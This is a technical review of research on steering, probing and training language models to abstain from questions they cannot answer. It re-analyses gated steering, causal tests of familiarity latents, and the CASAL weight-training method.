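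Roy and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers directly by steering seven models with a direction derived from their error probes. They tested six strengths on each model, and none of the 42 combinations corrected a single TriviaQA answer. They steered at only one layer and only at the last token before the answer, so a broader intervention might do better. They didn't count abstentions, and most of the models had never learned to decline. The result therefore provides little evidence about steering for abstention, but it gives no reason to expect steering to recover facts.

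### Steering only the flagged questions

Steering every question the same way costs correct answers. Gated steering first uses a detector to decide whether to push:

$$h' = h + g\,a\,v, \qquad g = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the detector's score is above a threshold,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Sadeghi and Becker used their "unknown" probe as the gate, with a threshold meant to flag about 10% of the questions the model answers correctly. They decided in advance that the gated version had to keep at least 80% of the extra abstention that steering every question caused on uncertain errors, and at most half of the extra abstention it caused on correct answers. They also tried the entropy of the first token as a gate.

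| Rise in abstention on uncertain errors / correct answers, in points | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question steered | 44.4 / 7.5 | 30.1 / 3.0 | 18.3 / 0.8 |
| Probe gate | 28.9 / 2.5 | 25.2 / 0.8 | 17.4 / 0.6 |
| Entropy gate | 40.0 / 3.4 | 22.8 / 1.3 | 18.0 / 0.6 |
| Every question steered more weakly | 24.9 / 2.5 | 12.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.6 |

The probe gate passed only in Qwen. In LLaMA it protected correct answers but lost too much of the gain on uncertain errors, and none of the other thresholds tested fixed this. In Gemma, steering without the gate lost only five correct answers out of 644, and the gate saved one of them, so its failure there is weak evidence against it. The entropy gate passed only in LLaMA.

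The last row of the table gives a fairer baseline, steering every question, but weakly enough to lose as many correct answers as the probe gate does. Using the gate to choose which questions to steer worked better in all three models, by a wide margin in Qwen and by two to four points in the others.

Gating mattered far more in Xiros and colleagues' experiments on unsolvable mathematics. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 variants with a missing or contradictory condition. One variant was to count the license plates whose two letters must be both different and the same. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model's written reply treated it as solvable. The two probes' directions were related but distinct, with a cosine similarity of 0.47 in Qwen3-4B.

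Steering that model without a gate made it reject problems it could solve. The false abstention rate rose from 1% to roughly 60–80% at high strengths, both with the direction for the written verdict and with a combination of the two directions. They then added a gate that steered a token only if the first probe gave a probability above 0.5 that the problem was unsolvable. This kept false abstentions low while the model still rejected more of the unsolvable problems. With the gate, the combined direction worked best in Qwen3-4B, while the first probe's direction alone did better in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

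In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering did not change the abstention rate at any strength, with or without the gate, even though the probes showed that the activations had moved in the intended direction.

A simpler method, telling the model that a problem might be unsolvable, also kept false abstentions low. All seven models that Xiros and colleagues tested rejected more unsolvable problems when told this. As with the payphone problem, the flaw is in the text of the problem, so these results may not carry over to facts a model hasn't learned.

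Hasanov and colleagues use a gate that varies smoothly between 0 and 1, depending on how active the abstention latents already are. On image questions, their method beat filters by the most when the question didn't fit the image, perhaps because they had used similar mismatches to find the latents. On the UNK-VQA test, steering without an SAE did almost as well, scoring 38.2 against 38.7.

### Would a printed "I don't know" do as well?

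If gated steering is strong enough to make the model decline every flagged question, it has the same effect as printing "I don't know" for each one. With weaker steering, the model still answers some flagged questions, and gating is useful only if most of those answers are correct.

Sadeghi and Becker's results with the entropy gate allow a rough comparison. These are approximate counts for LLaMA.

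| | Correct answers | Uncertain errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 845 | 180 | 259 |
| Flagged by the gate | 85 | 140 | 57 |
| Declined after steering the flagged questions | 29 | 72 | at most 14 |

Steering made the model decline about a third of the flagged correct answers, half of the flagged uncertain errors and at most a quarter of the flagged confident errors. It therefore keeps many correct answers that a printed abstention would withhold, but it keeps an even larger share of the confident errors. The answers the model still gives under steering are those it is confident in, whether or not they are correct.

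Printing "I don't know" would avoid about 197 errors in the table and lose 85 correct answers, or 2.3 errors avoided for each correct answer lost. Gated steering avoids 72 to 86 errors and loses 29 correct answers, so its ratio is slightly better but it avoids far fewer errors. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, printing raises the total score by 112 points and gated steering by at most 57. Printing also scores higher in Qwen and Gemma under this rule. In LLaMA, it scores higher unless an error loses less than about half a point.

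This doesn't prove that printing a fixed sentence is better than steering at every coverage. With a stricter gate threshold, printing could also lose only 29 correct answers, and steering could use a stronger push. Neither Sadeghi and Becker nor Xiros and colleagues compared the two methods at matched coverage, though Xiros and colleagues could have declared a problem unsolvable whenever their probe fired. One advantage of steering over a fixed sentence is that the model can generate an explanation of what is missing or a request for it, as Qwen3-4B did with the Pledge of Allegiance.

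## Whether the model itself uses the signal that steering finds

Steering can make a model decline a question, but it may do so through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Researchers who find a direction that raises abstention therefore still have to find out whether the model relies on it without steering. If it does, the direction helps explain why the model declines some questions and makes up answers to others. Otherwise, there is less reason to expect steering to make the model decline specifically the questions it can't answer.

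### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li separate four claims that are easy to run together. For a latent that responds to unknown entities, they are:

- Association: the latent is more active on unknown entities than on known ones.
- Control: pushing the latent changes how often the model abstains.
- Sufficiency: giving the latent the value it ordinarily takes on an unknown entity makes the model abstain on a known one.
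- Use: the model's own abstention depends on the latent, so it abstains less when the latent loses its ordinary value.

A good AUROC supports only the first claim, because a latent can track unknown names without affecting anything later in the model. Successful steering supports the second. It gives little evidence for the other two if it pushes the latent far outside the range of values it takes on ordinary inputs, because a push that large may trigger processes that ordinary values never trigger.

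A signal can predict a model's errors even if the model makes little use of it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found SAE latents that predicted which multiple-choice questions two small Gemma 3 models would get wrong. Editing those latents rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the direction of the effect was not stable when they changed the prompt format or the order of the options.

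### Copying values between matched questions

To test whether the feature is sufficient and whether the model uses it, Che and Li use only values that the feature takes on real questions. They pair a question about a known entity with one of the same type about an unknown entity, run the model on both, and record the feature's value at the last token of each name. They then use these values in three tests.

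- Installation runs the known question again with the value from the unknown one.
- Removal runs the unknown question again with the value from the known one.
- Downstream rescue starts from the unknown question. The researchers edit an earlier layer in a way that lowers both the feature and the abstention rate. They leave that edit in place, restore the feature's original value at a later layer, and measure how much abstention returns.

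Let $Y(q, z)$ be the abstention rate on questions $q$ when the feature has the value $z$, with $k$ for known and $u$ for unknown. The first two tests give the fractions

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(k, z_u) - Y(k, z_k)}{Y(u, z_u) - Y(k, z_k)}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{Y(u, z_u) - Y(u, z_k)}{Y(u, z_u) - Y(k, z_k)} .$$

When a value is installed, its effect is the increase in abstention divided by the ordinary difference in abstention between unknown and known questions. In one set of 148 pairs, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined 45 known and 86 unknown questions, a difference of 41. If installing a value raises the number of known questions declined from 45 to 56, that value accounts for 11/41, or 27%, of the difference. For rescue, the fraction is the abstention restored divided by the abstention the earlier edit removed.

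Installation measures sufficiency, while removal and rescue measure use. To check that high scores are possible, Che and Li ran the tests on 147 latents that earlier work had linked to grammar in Pythia-70M, a very small model. These latents help the model choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Installation and removal each accounted for about 95% of the difference between singular and plural, and rescue restored 88% of what the earlier edit had changed.

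### The audit of the entity latents

Che and Li first repeated Ferrando and colleagues' method, steering with the unknown-entity latent from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. On 400 questions about unknown entities, abstention rose from 33% to 79%. Counting abstentions by matching set phrases, as the original study did, gave 92% for the same steered replies. The two counting methods gave nearly the same result for the unsteered replies (130 and 132 abstentions), so phrase matching exaggerated the effect of steering.

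The push raised the latent to about 118, far above its highest value on 400 unedited questions, which was 31.7. In a second experiment, Che and Li used 400 new questions and set the latent to a chosen value only at the last token of the name.

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 38.5% |
| 118, the value that steering reaches | 49.0% |

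The high but natural value added 1.5 points, which could be due to chance, and the extreme value added 12. That is only about a quarter of the effect of the published steering, which also pushes the tokens after the name, so most of the published effect seems to depend on those later tokens.

Copying values between the 148 matched pairs had little effect either. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value reproduced 12% of the difference in abstention, and installing the known-entity latent's value reproduced 5%. Removing these values eliminated 7% and 20%, respectively. All four results are compatible with no effect, but the sample is small and the 95% interval for the 12% estimate extends to 34%, so a modest contribution is still possible. The copied values differed from the originals by 4.6 units on average, far less than the roughly 113 units that the published steering adds.

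Changing the known-entity latent did not improve factual recall either. Che and Li returned to the questions that Gemma 2 2B answered better with a common name than with a rare one. They kept the rare name in the prompt but replaced the whole activation there with the one from the common name, which raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the full benefit of the common name. When they copied only the latent's value, accuracy changed by −0.2 points. The activation at the name evidently contains what the model needs to answer better, but not in this latent.

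A flaw in the method could also explain such small effects. To check, Che and Li fitted a separate direction from prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. They then set its value at a single token to the usual value for refusals, which raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts. So edits within the natural range can change this model's behaviour, at least when the signal is an instruction.

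### Opposite results in Llama and Gemma

An SAE may split the model's representation of familiarity over many latents, which would make any single latent look unimportant. Che and Li therefore also tested mean-difference directions between known and unknown entities, again at the last token of the entity's name.

| Share of the difference or edit accounted for | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
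| Mean difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% | 26% |
| Mean difference, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% | 9% |

Llama declined 120 of 400 questions about known entities and 299 of 400 about unknown ones. Setting the direction to its usual value for unknown entities raised refusals on the known questions to 280, so that value is nearly enough to produce the higher refusal rate. But removing it from the unknown questions lowered refusals there only to 287. In Gemma, removal had the larger effect.

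Backup pathways could produce this contrast. Suppose a model declines to answer if either of two internal signals marks the entity as unknown, and the tested direction is one of them. For a known entity, both signals are off, so switching on the direction is enough to make the model decline. For an unknown entity, both are on, so if a researcher switches the direction off, the other signal still makes the model decline. Removing the direction then seems to have no effect, which is roughly what happened in Llama.

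Suppose the model declines only if *both* signals are on. Adding one signal to a known entity would then do nothing, because the other is still off, but removing one from an unknown entity would stop the model from declining. Gemma's results tend toward this pattern.

The two arrangements also predict different rescue results. If an earlier edit turns off both signals, restoring one should bring back all the abstention in the first arrangement and none in the second. Gemma's 9% fits the second arrangement, but Llama's 26% is much lower than the first predicts. The earlier edit, three layers below, may have changed what later tokens received from the name, and restoring one value at the name would not repair that. Che and Li also cite earlier studies in which later parts of a model compensated for an edited attention head or layer. This could make both removal and rescue understate how much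 the model uses a direction.

Removing a signal at one token is therefore a weak test when the same information exists in several places. Removing Che and Li's refusal direction at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The same may be true of the unknown-entity latent. Abstention fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues removed the latent's direction from the weights, and they took this as a sign that the direction plays a crucial role. The 7% from Che and Li's removal test doesn't refute that, since they changed only one token. But removing a direction everywhere also removes anything else the model uses it for, so the drop doesn't establish that the model uses the latent as a sign of an unknown entity.

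### Near-perfect detection with weak control

Galeone and colleagues approached the gap between association and control by comparing directions. Their detectors of invented entities were perfect or nearly so, but most did little to make Gemma 2 2B decline:

- Adding the mean-difference direction made the model decline *fewer* questions about invented entities.
- Multiplying the activity of an SAE latent that responds to invented names by up to 50 did not change how often the model declined.
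- Switching off the 500 neurons that best separated the two classes in one layer had no effect.

A fourth direction worked better. Galeone and colleagues built it from the model's output matrix, which has one row of numbers for every token. A token gets a high score when its row points the same way as the final activation, so adding a row to the activation raises that token's score. Their detection direction is the average row for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" minus the average row for confident ones such as "Paris". Adding it lowered the share of invented answers from about 70% to 40% on 100 questions about invented things and caused no false refusals on 50 real questions. The phrase "failed control" in the paper's title is a poor description of this result.

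They built a refusal direction in the same way and report that its cosine with the detection direction is 0.12, which would put the two at an angle of about 83 degrees. They take this as a measure of how far detection is from control. But the two directions share tokens:

| | Promoted tokens | Subtracted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
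| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

"I" and "The" have the same sign in both directions, which raises the cosine, and "It" has opposite signs, which lowers it. We can estimate the combined effect by assuming that the rows of different tokens are perpendicular and equally long. Each token has a weight of 1/5 in the first direction and 1/4 in the second, so each shared token contributes 1/20:

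$$\cos = \frac{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20} - \frac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{10/25}\,\sqrt{8/16}} \approx 0.11 .$$

This check is rough because real rows are neither perpendicular nor equally long, but the shared tokens alone would give almost exactly the reported value. They could also explain why the cosine was similar in all four models tested (0.12 to 0.20) and almost the same before and after Gemma's instruction tuning, since Galeone and colleagues used the same word lists throughout. The cosine may therefore depend more on the word lists than on how the model links detection to refusal.

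The mean-difference direction avoids the problem because it uses no chosen tokens, and its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. But a low cosine doesn't prove that two directions have different effects. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B that were 50 to 81 degrees apart and all made the model begin its reply as if refusing. Galeone and colleagues themselves conclude that the cosine can't predict whether a behaviour is steerable.

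They also tried turning the detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On new questions, steering with the turned direction raised the share of questions the model declined from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. The test compared the turned direction only with no steering. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the model declined 17 with the unturned direction and 18 with the turned one, so the benefit of turning it is unproven.

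The steering tests are also small, with 15 invented and 15 real entities in the other model families. Like the detection results, they rely on invented entities, so their findings may not apply to real facts that a model never learned.

### Evidence that models use confidence

Kumaran and colleagues argue that models use an internal signal, their confidence in their answer, to decide whether to abstain. In their multiple-choice test, GPT-4o first answered questions without the option to abstain, which gave a measure of its confidence, and then answered the same questions with that option. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times larger than that of question difficulty, the topic and wording of the question, or how easily a search found relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

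This is good evidence of association, and because Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence before abstention was possible, the decision to abstain can't have affected that measurement. They then tested for causation in Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's activations on 25 questions with a high margin between the best answer and the abstention option, and subtracted the average on 25 questions with a low margin. They added or subtracted the resulting vector while the model answered new questions. The abstention rate was 28% without steering, fell to 7% with the strongest steering toward high confidence, and rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering toward low confidence.

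The push was at most 6% of the length of a typical activation, compared with about 200% for the published steering of the entity latents, so the effect is less likely to have come from disruption alone. But the researchers set the strength as a fraction of the activation's length instead of copying values from matched questions. The experiment therefore tests whether the signal can control the model's behavior, not whether it is sufficient for that behavior or whether the model uses it.

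Part of the result also follows from the definition of the margin, which is the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The direction may therefore represent the choice between answering and abstaining as much as confidence in the answer. Steering along a direction for that choice would change abstention even if the model never estimated whether its answer was correct.

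The same problem affects their estimate of how the steering works. In a mediation analysis, they attributed 67% of steering's effect to changed confidence and 26% to a changed rule for using that confidence. But they measured the change in confidence as the rise in the best answer's probability minus the rise in the abstention option's probability. The model always chooses the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when abstaining has a higher probability than every answer. A confidence measure that includes the abstention option's probability is therefore bound to explain much of the abstention.

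Kumaran and colleagues also had models rate their confidence in words, in a separate step after seeing their own earlier answer. In all four models, these ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the confidence measured from the probabilities, a result that is harder to explain away. The ratings were worse than the probabilities at predicting whether an answer was correct, so a signal can evidently be linked to abstention without being a good guide to errors.

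### Declining by default or answering by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a model might use familiarity, based on tracing the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In this account, a "can't answer" response is on by default, and features that respond to known entities inhibit it. The model can then hallucinate if it lacks the fact the user wants but the name is familiar enough to switch off the default. Kalai's birthday would be an example.

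IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test in which researchers asked Claude about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Claude at first declined to answer, but it began to hallucinate when the researchers injected signals of familiarity. This supports control, and it would also support sufficiency if the injected signals were no stronger than those a real, familiar name produces.

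Models may differ in whether they answer or decline by default. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, and all 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended. It answered every question about earlier events, even obscure ones, which it got wrong about two thirds of the time. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and declines only when something in the question, such as a recent year, prompts it to. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei suspects that post-training determines the default.

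Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit the default-refusal account easily either. Without steering, it declined only 34 of 100 questions about unknown songs in Che and Li's test. If declining were the default, Ferrando and colleagues' known-entity latent could hardly explain most of the other answers by being mistakenly active, because it was active on only 6% of new song titles. Other features may also switch off the default.

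Qwen's refusals also depend heavily on how the reply begins. Kazei pushed the activation once, at the last token of the prompt, along a direction for refusal. When the push was nearly as large as the activation, 97% of 30 previously wrong replies opened like a refusal, typically with "As of". Only 30% ended up as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to begin with "As of", without changing the activations, also turned about one reply in three into a refusal. The direction seems to control the first word, and the rest of the reply follows from the text so far.

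Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine this first word. They subtracted the score of the likeliest token that would begin an abstention from the score of the likeliest token that would begin an answer. They then learned a setting between 0 and 1 for every attention head and feed-forward block in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and kept the parts whose settings resisted pressure to rise or fall. These made up about 5% of the parts. Those that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining in later ones.

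In their view, a model hallucinates when the late push toward abstention is too weak to overcome the early push toward an answer. Strengthening the parts that push toward abstention by up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions the model answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions it declined from 32% to 41.5%. Even with a thousandfold increase, the model still answered many unanswerable questions.

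When Nguyen and colleagues deleted the parts that supposedly favour answering, the models answered more often, switching from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of inputs and the other way on only 3.4%. The deletion also made the scores worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These parts may therefore do more to distinguish the two kinds of question than to push for an answer. Deleting them is still better evidence than steering that the models use them, because the models' own behaviour changed when the parts were missing.

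The models also seem to contain more information than they use. A small classifier given the separate contributions of these parts was 12 points more accurate than the models' own scores at deciding whether to answer or abstain. But the questions had no definite answer or were missing evidence, and Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Do the findings conflict?

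Much of the apparent disagreement comes from tests of different signals at different points in the model.

| | Signal | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Che and Li | Familiarity, at the last token of the name | Copying ordinary values at one token |
| Galeone and colleagues | Whether an entity is invented, at the end of the prompt | Pushing in late layers |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Answer against abstention, after the options | Small push in middle layers |
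| Lindsey and colleagues | Known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injecting familiarity |
| Kazei | How the reply opens, at the end of the prompt | One large push |

A model could use confidence to decide whether to abstain and still make little use of one particular familiarity latent. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues could barely read confidence from the activations at the end of the question; it became readable only after the model had processed the answer options. An edit at the name comes much earlier, when many other signals can still influence the decision.

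Che and Li's results are also consistent with Anthropic's account. The ordinary value of Llama's mean-difference direction was nearly enough to turn answers into abstentions, as we would expect if a loss of familiarity released a default refusal. Their evidence counts against the narrower claim that the two published latents carry most of the difference in Gemma 2 2B.

The accounts of Kazei and of Lindsey and colleagues differ on whether models decline by default. Declining cannot be the default in all these models if Qwen3-1.7B answers every question about events before its cutoff. Both accounts can be right only if different models have learned different defaults, which is plausible given how much refusal rates vary between models of similar size.

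Even a signal that a model clearly uses may predict poorly whether its answers are correct. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predicted its correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Once Kumaran and colleagues accounted for the two kinds of confidence, any remaining information about correctness predicted abstention at close to chance (AUROC 0.51). This fits their steering results, in which coverage changed far more than risk. If the model's confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, steering it will mainly change how often the model answers.

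## Training the steering effect into the weights

Steering at run time doesn't change the model's weights, so a developer has to apply it to every question and usually run a detector as well. CASAL, which Yang and colleagues developed at Meta and presented at ICLR 2026, builds the steering into the weights. It trains one layer to move the activations on unknown questions toward abstention and those on known questions away from it.

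### How CASAL works

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the paper, the procedure is:

1. The model answers each training question ten times, and the replies determine whether the question counts as known or unknown.
2. The researchers record the activation $a(x)$ at the last token of each question in layer 16 of 32. They average these over the unknown questions and over the known ones, and subtract to get the mean-difference direction $v = \bar a_u - \bar a_k$.
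3. They give every question a target activation:

$$t(x) = \begin{cases} a(x) + 4v & \text{if the question is unknown,}\\ a(x) - 4v & \text{if it is known.}\end{cases}$$

4. They copy layer 16 out of the model and train one weight matrix in its feed-forward block until the layer's output $\hat a(x)$ comes close to the target.
5. They put the trained matrix back in the model.

The loss in step 4 is the squared distance to the target, averaged separately over the unknown questions $U$ and the known questions $K$:

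$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in U}\lVert t(x)-\hat a(x)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{x\in K}\lVert t(x)-\hat a(x)\rVert^2 .$$

CASAL relies on the later layers to turn the shifted activation into an abstention, because its loss contains no text such as the "I don't know" answers used in fine-tuning. The model must therefore already have some tendency to abstain. To choose the layer, Yang and colleagues steered the model at each candidate layer before training and looked for one where it answered few unknown questions but still got the known ones right.

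If the layer reached every target exactly, the averages for known and unknown questions would be nine times as far apart as before ($v + 2\cdot 4v = 9v$). Yang and colleagues report that the two groups separate more clearly and hallucination falls as training goes on. They take this as evidence that the model has learned to represent its knowledge more faithfully. But the loss function rewards exactly this separation, so the separation mainly shows that the training worked as designed.

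### Why CASAL needs no gate

The trained model receives no label marking a new question as known or unknown. The layer's only input is the activations from the layer below, so training can reduce the loss only if the layer learns to use some difference in those activations between known and unknown questions.

Suppose that the layer can't tell a group of similar questions apart, and that a share $q$ of them is unknown. (Assume also that the training set has equally many known and unknown questions.) The layer has to move them all by the same amount, although the target is $+4v$ for some and $-4v$ for the others. The squared error is smallest at the average,

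$$4v\,q - 4v\,(1-q) = 4\,(2q-1)\,v .$$

The push toward abstention is at full strength when every question in the group is unknown, falls to zero at $q = 0.5$, and is equally strong in the opposite direction when every question is known. The trained layer therefore acts as both a detector and a gate. A single matrix may not reach this ideal, but the loss falls as it gets closer.

The formula also suggests where CASAL will fail. The model could answer only one of the five questions about footballers' birthplaces, but with $q = 0.8$, the layer pushes all five toward abstention by $2.4v$. CASAL can therefore cause over-abstention for the same reason that fine-tuning does. Confident errors could be worse, because if the activations on such a question resemble those on known questions, the layer pushes the model toward giving its wrong answer. Yang and colleagues don't report uncertain and confident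 errors separately, so their results don't show how often this happens.

The new matrix processes every token, although the loss covers only the last token of a question. This could have damaged other abilities, but the trained model scored almost the same as before on general knowledge (MMLU, 68.0% both times), school mathematics (77.0% against 77.5%) and graduate-level science (33.2% against 33.3%).

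### Comparison with other kinds of training

Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and GRPO. In one experiment, they trained on TriviaQA questions drawn from Wikipedia and tested on TriviaQA questions drawn from the wider web. They define the hallucination rate as the share of unknown questions that the model attempts.

| TriviaQA, web questions | Unknown questions attempted | Known questions declined | Known questions answered correctly |
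|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.7% | 7.9% | 95.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 35.4% | 15.1% | 90.3% |
| Preference optimization | 33.8% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 18.1% | 87.3% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 11.7% | 90.1% |

All four methods make the model attempt about a third fewer unknown questions, and the differences between CASAL, preference optimization and GRPO are within the reported margins of error. CASAL's main advantage is that the model declines fewer questions it can answer.

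The percentages don't show how much is lost in exchange for these gains, because the web part of TriviaQA contains nearly three times as many known questions as unknown ones for this model. Applying the rates to that mix, and counting every attempt at an unknown question as an error, gives these changes from the untrained model.

| Per 1,000 questions | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
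| Supervised fine-tuning | 41 | 41 |
| Preference optimization | 45 | 56 |
| GRPO | 47 | 63 |
| CASAL | 49 | 42 |

CASAL has the best ratio, losing nearly one correct answer for every error it avoids, whereas declining at random would lose about five. With a penalty of 1 for an error, CASAL gains only 7 points per 1,000 questions over no training, and preference optimization and GRPO lose points.

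PopQA is much more favourable to all the methods, because the model fails on nearly three quarters of its clearly labelled questions. When Yang and colleagues trained on one group of PopQA questions and tested on another, CASAL cut the share of unknown questions attempted from 74.4% to 23.4%. The other methods reached 24.0–24.9%. Over-abstention rose only slightly, from 18.2% to 19.1%, but accuracy on known questions fell from 91.1% to 84.3%. By the same calculation, CASAL and supervised fine-tuning perform almost equally well. CASAL avoids about 375 errors per 1,000 questions and loses 18 correct answers, while supervised fine-tuning avoids 370 and loses 14.

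Yang and colleagues did not match coverage, and each method has only one setting. On the TriviaQA mix, the rates imply that CASAL answers about 73% of the questions and the other methods 69–72%, so coverage is nearly matched there anyway. The comparison also includes no confidence filter built from the same labels, which is a more serious gap.

The strength of the trained baselines is also hard to judge. The paper doesn't specify the reward used in the GRPO runs, though the reward for abstaining can determine whether a model answers every question or none. It describes preference pairs in which answers are preferred and refusals are rejected. Training on such pairs should make a model abstain less, yet the model abstained more, so the description is probably incomplete.

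### What the phrase lists count

A program counted a reply as an abstention if it contained any of several set phrases, and as correct if it contained the right answer. A hedged but correct answer could therefore count as both.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model declined 15.1% of the known TriviaQA questions and answered 90.3% correctly. These add up to 105.4%, so at least 5.4% of the replies must have counted as both refusals and correct answers. For CASAL, the overlap is at least 1.8%. The share of replies that lack the right answer is nearly the same for both methods, at 9.7% for supervised fine-tuning and 9.9% for CASAL. Much of CASAL's advantage in over-abstention may therefore come from how the models phrase correct answers.

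The list of phrases has gaps too. Yang and colleagues print ten replies that the trained model gave when asked about the religion of Father Jean Bernard. Most use wording such as "unable to verify" or "couldn't find". None of the ten contains a phrase from the published list, so a program using that list would count them all as hallucinations. Yang and colleagues presumably used a longer list in their evaluation, since the reported hallucination rates would otherwise be much higher.

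Some replies combine an abstention with a new claim. When asked about the genre of "I Wanna Be A Hippy", the trained model said in one reply that it lacked the information to identify the song, but it also named the artist as Technotronic, when the song is by Technohead. If the phrase search counts such replies as clean abstentions, it overstates CASAL's effect, as it did for run-time steering in Che and Li's test.

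### Transfer to another dataset and other models

The paper's most striking result comes from training on TriviaQA and testing on EntityQA, a set of questions about players, films, cities and songs that Ferrando and colleagues compiled.

| EntityQA, after training on TriviaQA | Unknown questions attempted | Known questions declined | Known questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, as printed | 50.7% | 12.9% | 95.8% |
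| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.1% | 29.8% | 80.8% |
| Preference optimization | 18.3% | 22.0% | 87.4% |
| GRPO | 12.8% | 17.3% | 85.2% |
| CASAL | 11.7% | 13.8% | 95.8% |

The first row is doubtful, and so is the drop from 50.7% to 11.7% on an unfamiliar dataset with no loss of accuracy, which would be an excellent result. The row's figures, 50.74% and 95.82%, match those for the TriviaQA web questions, a different dataset, to two decimal places. Elsewhere, the same paper reports that the untrained model has an accuracy of 88.59% on known EntityQA questions and an over-abstention rate of 8.94%. Most likely, someone copied two TriviaQA figures into the wrong table.

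If 88.59% is the right baseline, CASAL raised accuracy on known questions by seven points, which is hard to explain because the method teaches the model no facts. The size of the drop in hallucination is unknown whichever baseline is right. Yang and colleagues' first version of the paper, released in September 2025, has the same baseline. It reports that the model still attempted 28.8% of the unknown questions in the TriviaQA training data after CASAL, while the December version reports 18.2%.

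The comparison among the four trained models doesn't depend on the baseline. CASAL attempts about as many unknown questions as GRPO and is clearly more accurate on known ones. Supervised fine-tuning transfers worst, with nearly 30% over-abstention. This is the paper's best evidence that CASAL learns something more general than the other methods, although the error in the baseline is a reason to replicate the result.

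CASAL also worked on other kinds of model. In OLMoE, whose feed-forward blocks consist of many "experts" that each process only some of the tokens, the share of unknown questions attempted fell by 43 percentage points, with no loss of accuracy on known ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images, that share fell from 72% to 33% on photographs of food, while over-abstention rose from 14% to 25%, about as much as with the other methods. Yang and colleagues have not tested CASAL on reasoning models or on long replies.

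### Savings in data and computing

With 640 training examples, CASAL matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800. It may need less data because each example supplies a target for all 4,096 numbers in an activation, and the targets for one class all involve the same shift.

Yang and colleagues also calculate that training takes about 30 times less computation per token than LoRA fine-tuning. If $N$ is the number of weights outside the vocabulary tables, the costs in arithmetic operations per token are roughly:

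- $6N$ for full fine-tuning, of which $2N$ is for running the model forward and $4N$ for working out how to change the weights;
- $2N$ for LoRA, which changes few weights but still has to run the whole model;
- $0.06N$ for CASAL, which runs and trains a matrix with about 1% of the weights.

The ratio of the last two figures is about 33. CASAL also computes its loss at a single token, whereas the other methods process the whole reply, so its advantage grows with reply length.

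These figures cover only step 4. Before that, the model has to write ten replies to every question, run once more to record the activations, and write further replies while the researchers look for the best layer. Yang and colleagues leave out the labelling because the rival methods need it too. That is fair when comparing training methods, but a developer's total computation will fall by much less than a factor of 30. Training took two to five minutes on one graphics processor.

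### Comparison with run-time steering

CASAL is more convenient than run-time steering, and Yang and colleagues argue that it also works better. They tested it in each layer of Llama against contrastive activation addition, a common form of run-time steering that adds the same vector for every input. In the middle layers, both methods made the model attempt far fewer unknown questions. On known questions, however, run-time steering reduced accuracy from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30, whereas CASAL kept it at roughly 70–80% or higher in layers 10 to 20.

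The collapse to 10% is a poor measure of what run-time steering can do because it comes from steering at layer 30 of 32, which few researchers would choose. CASAL's recipe uses layer 16. A fair test would use each method's best layer and compare the methods at the same coverage.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the accuracy was lost. According to the main text, refusals of known questions rose significantly in the late layers, but the figure caption gives a rate of about 10–15% for both methods across the layers. If the caption is right, most of the lost answers became wrong or garbled replies, which would mean that run-time steering in the late layers broke the model rather than making it too cautious.

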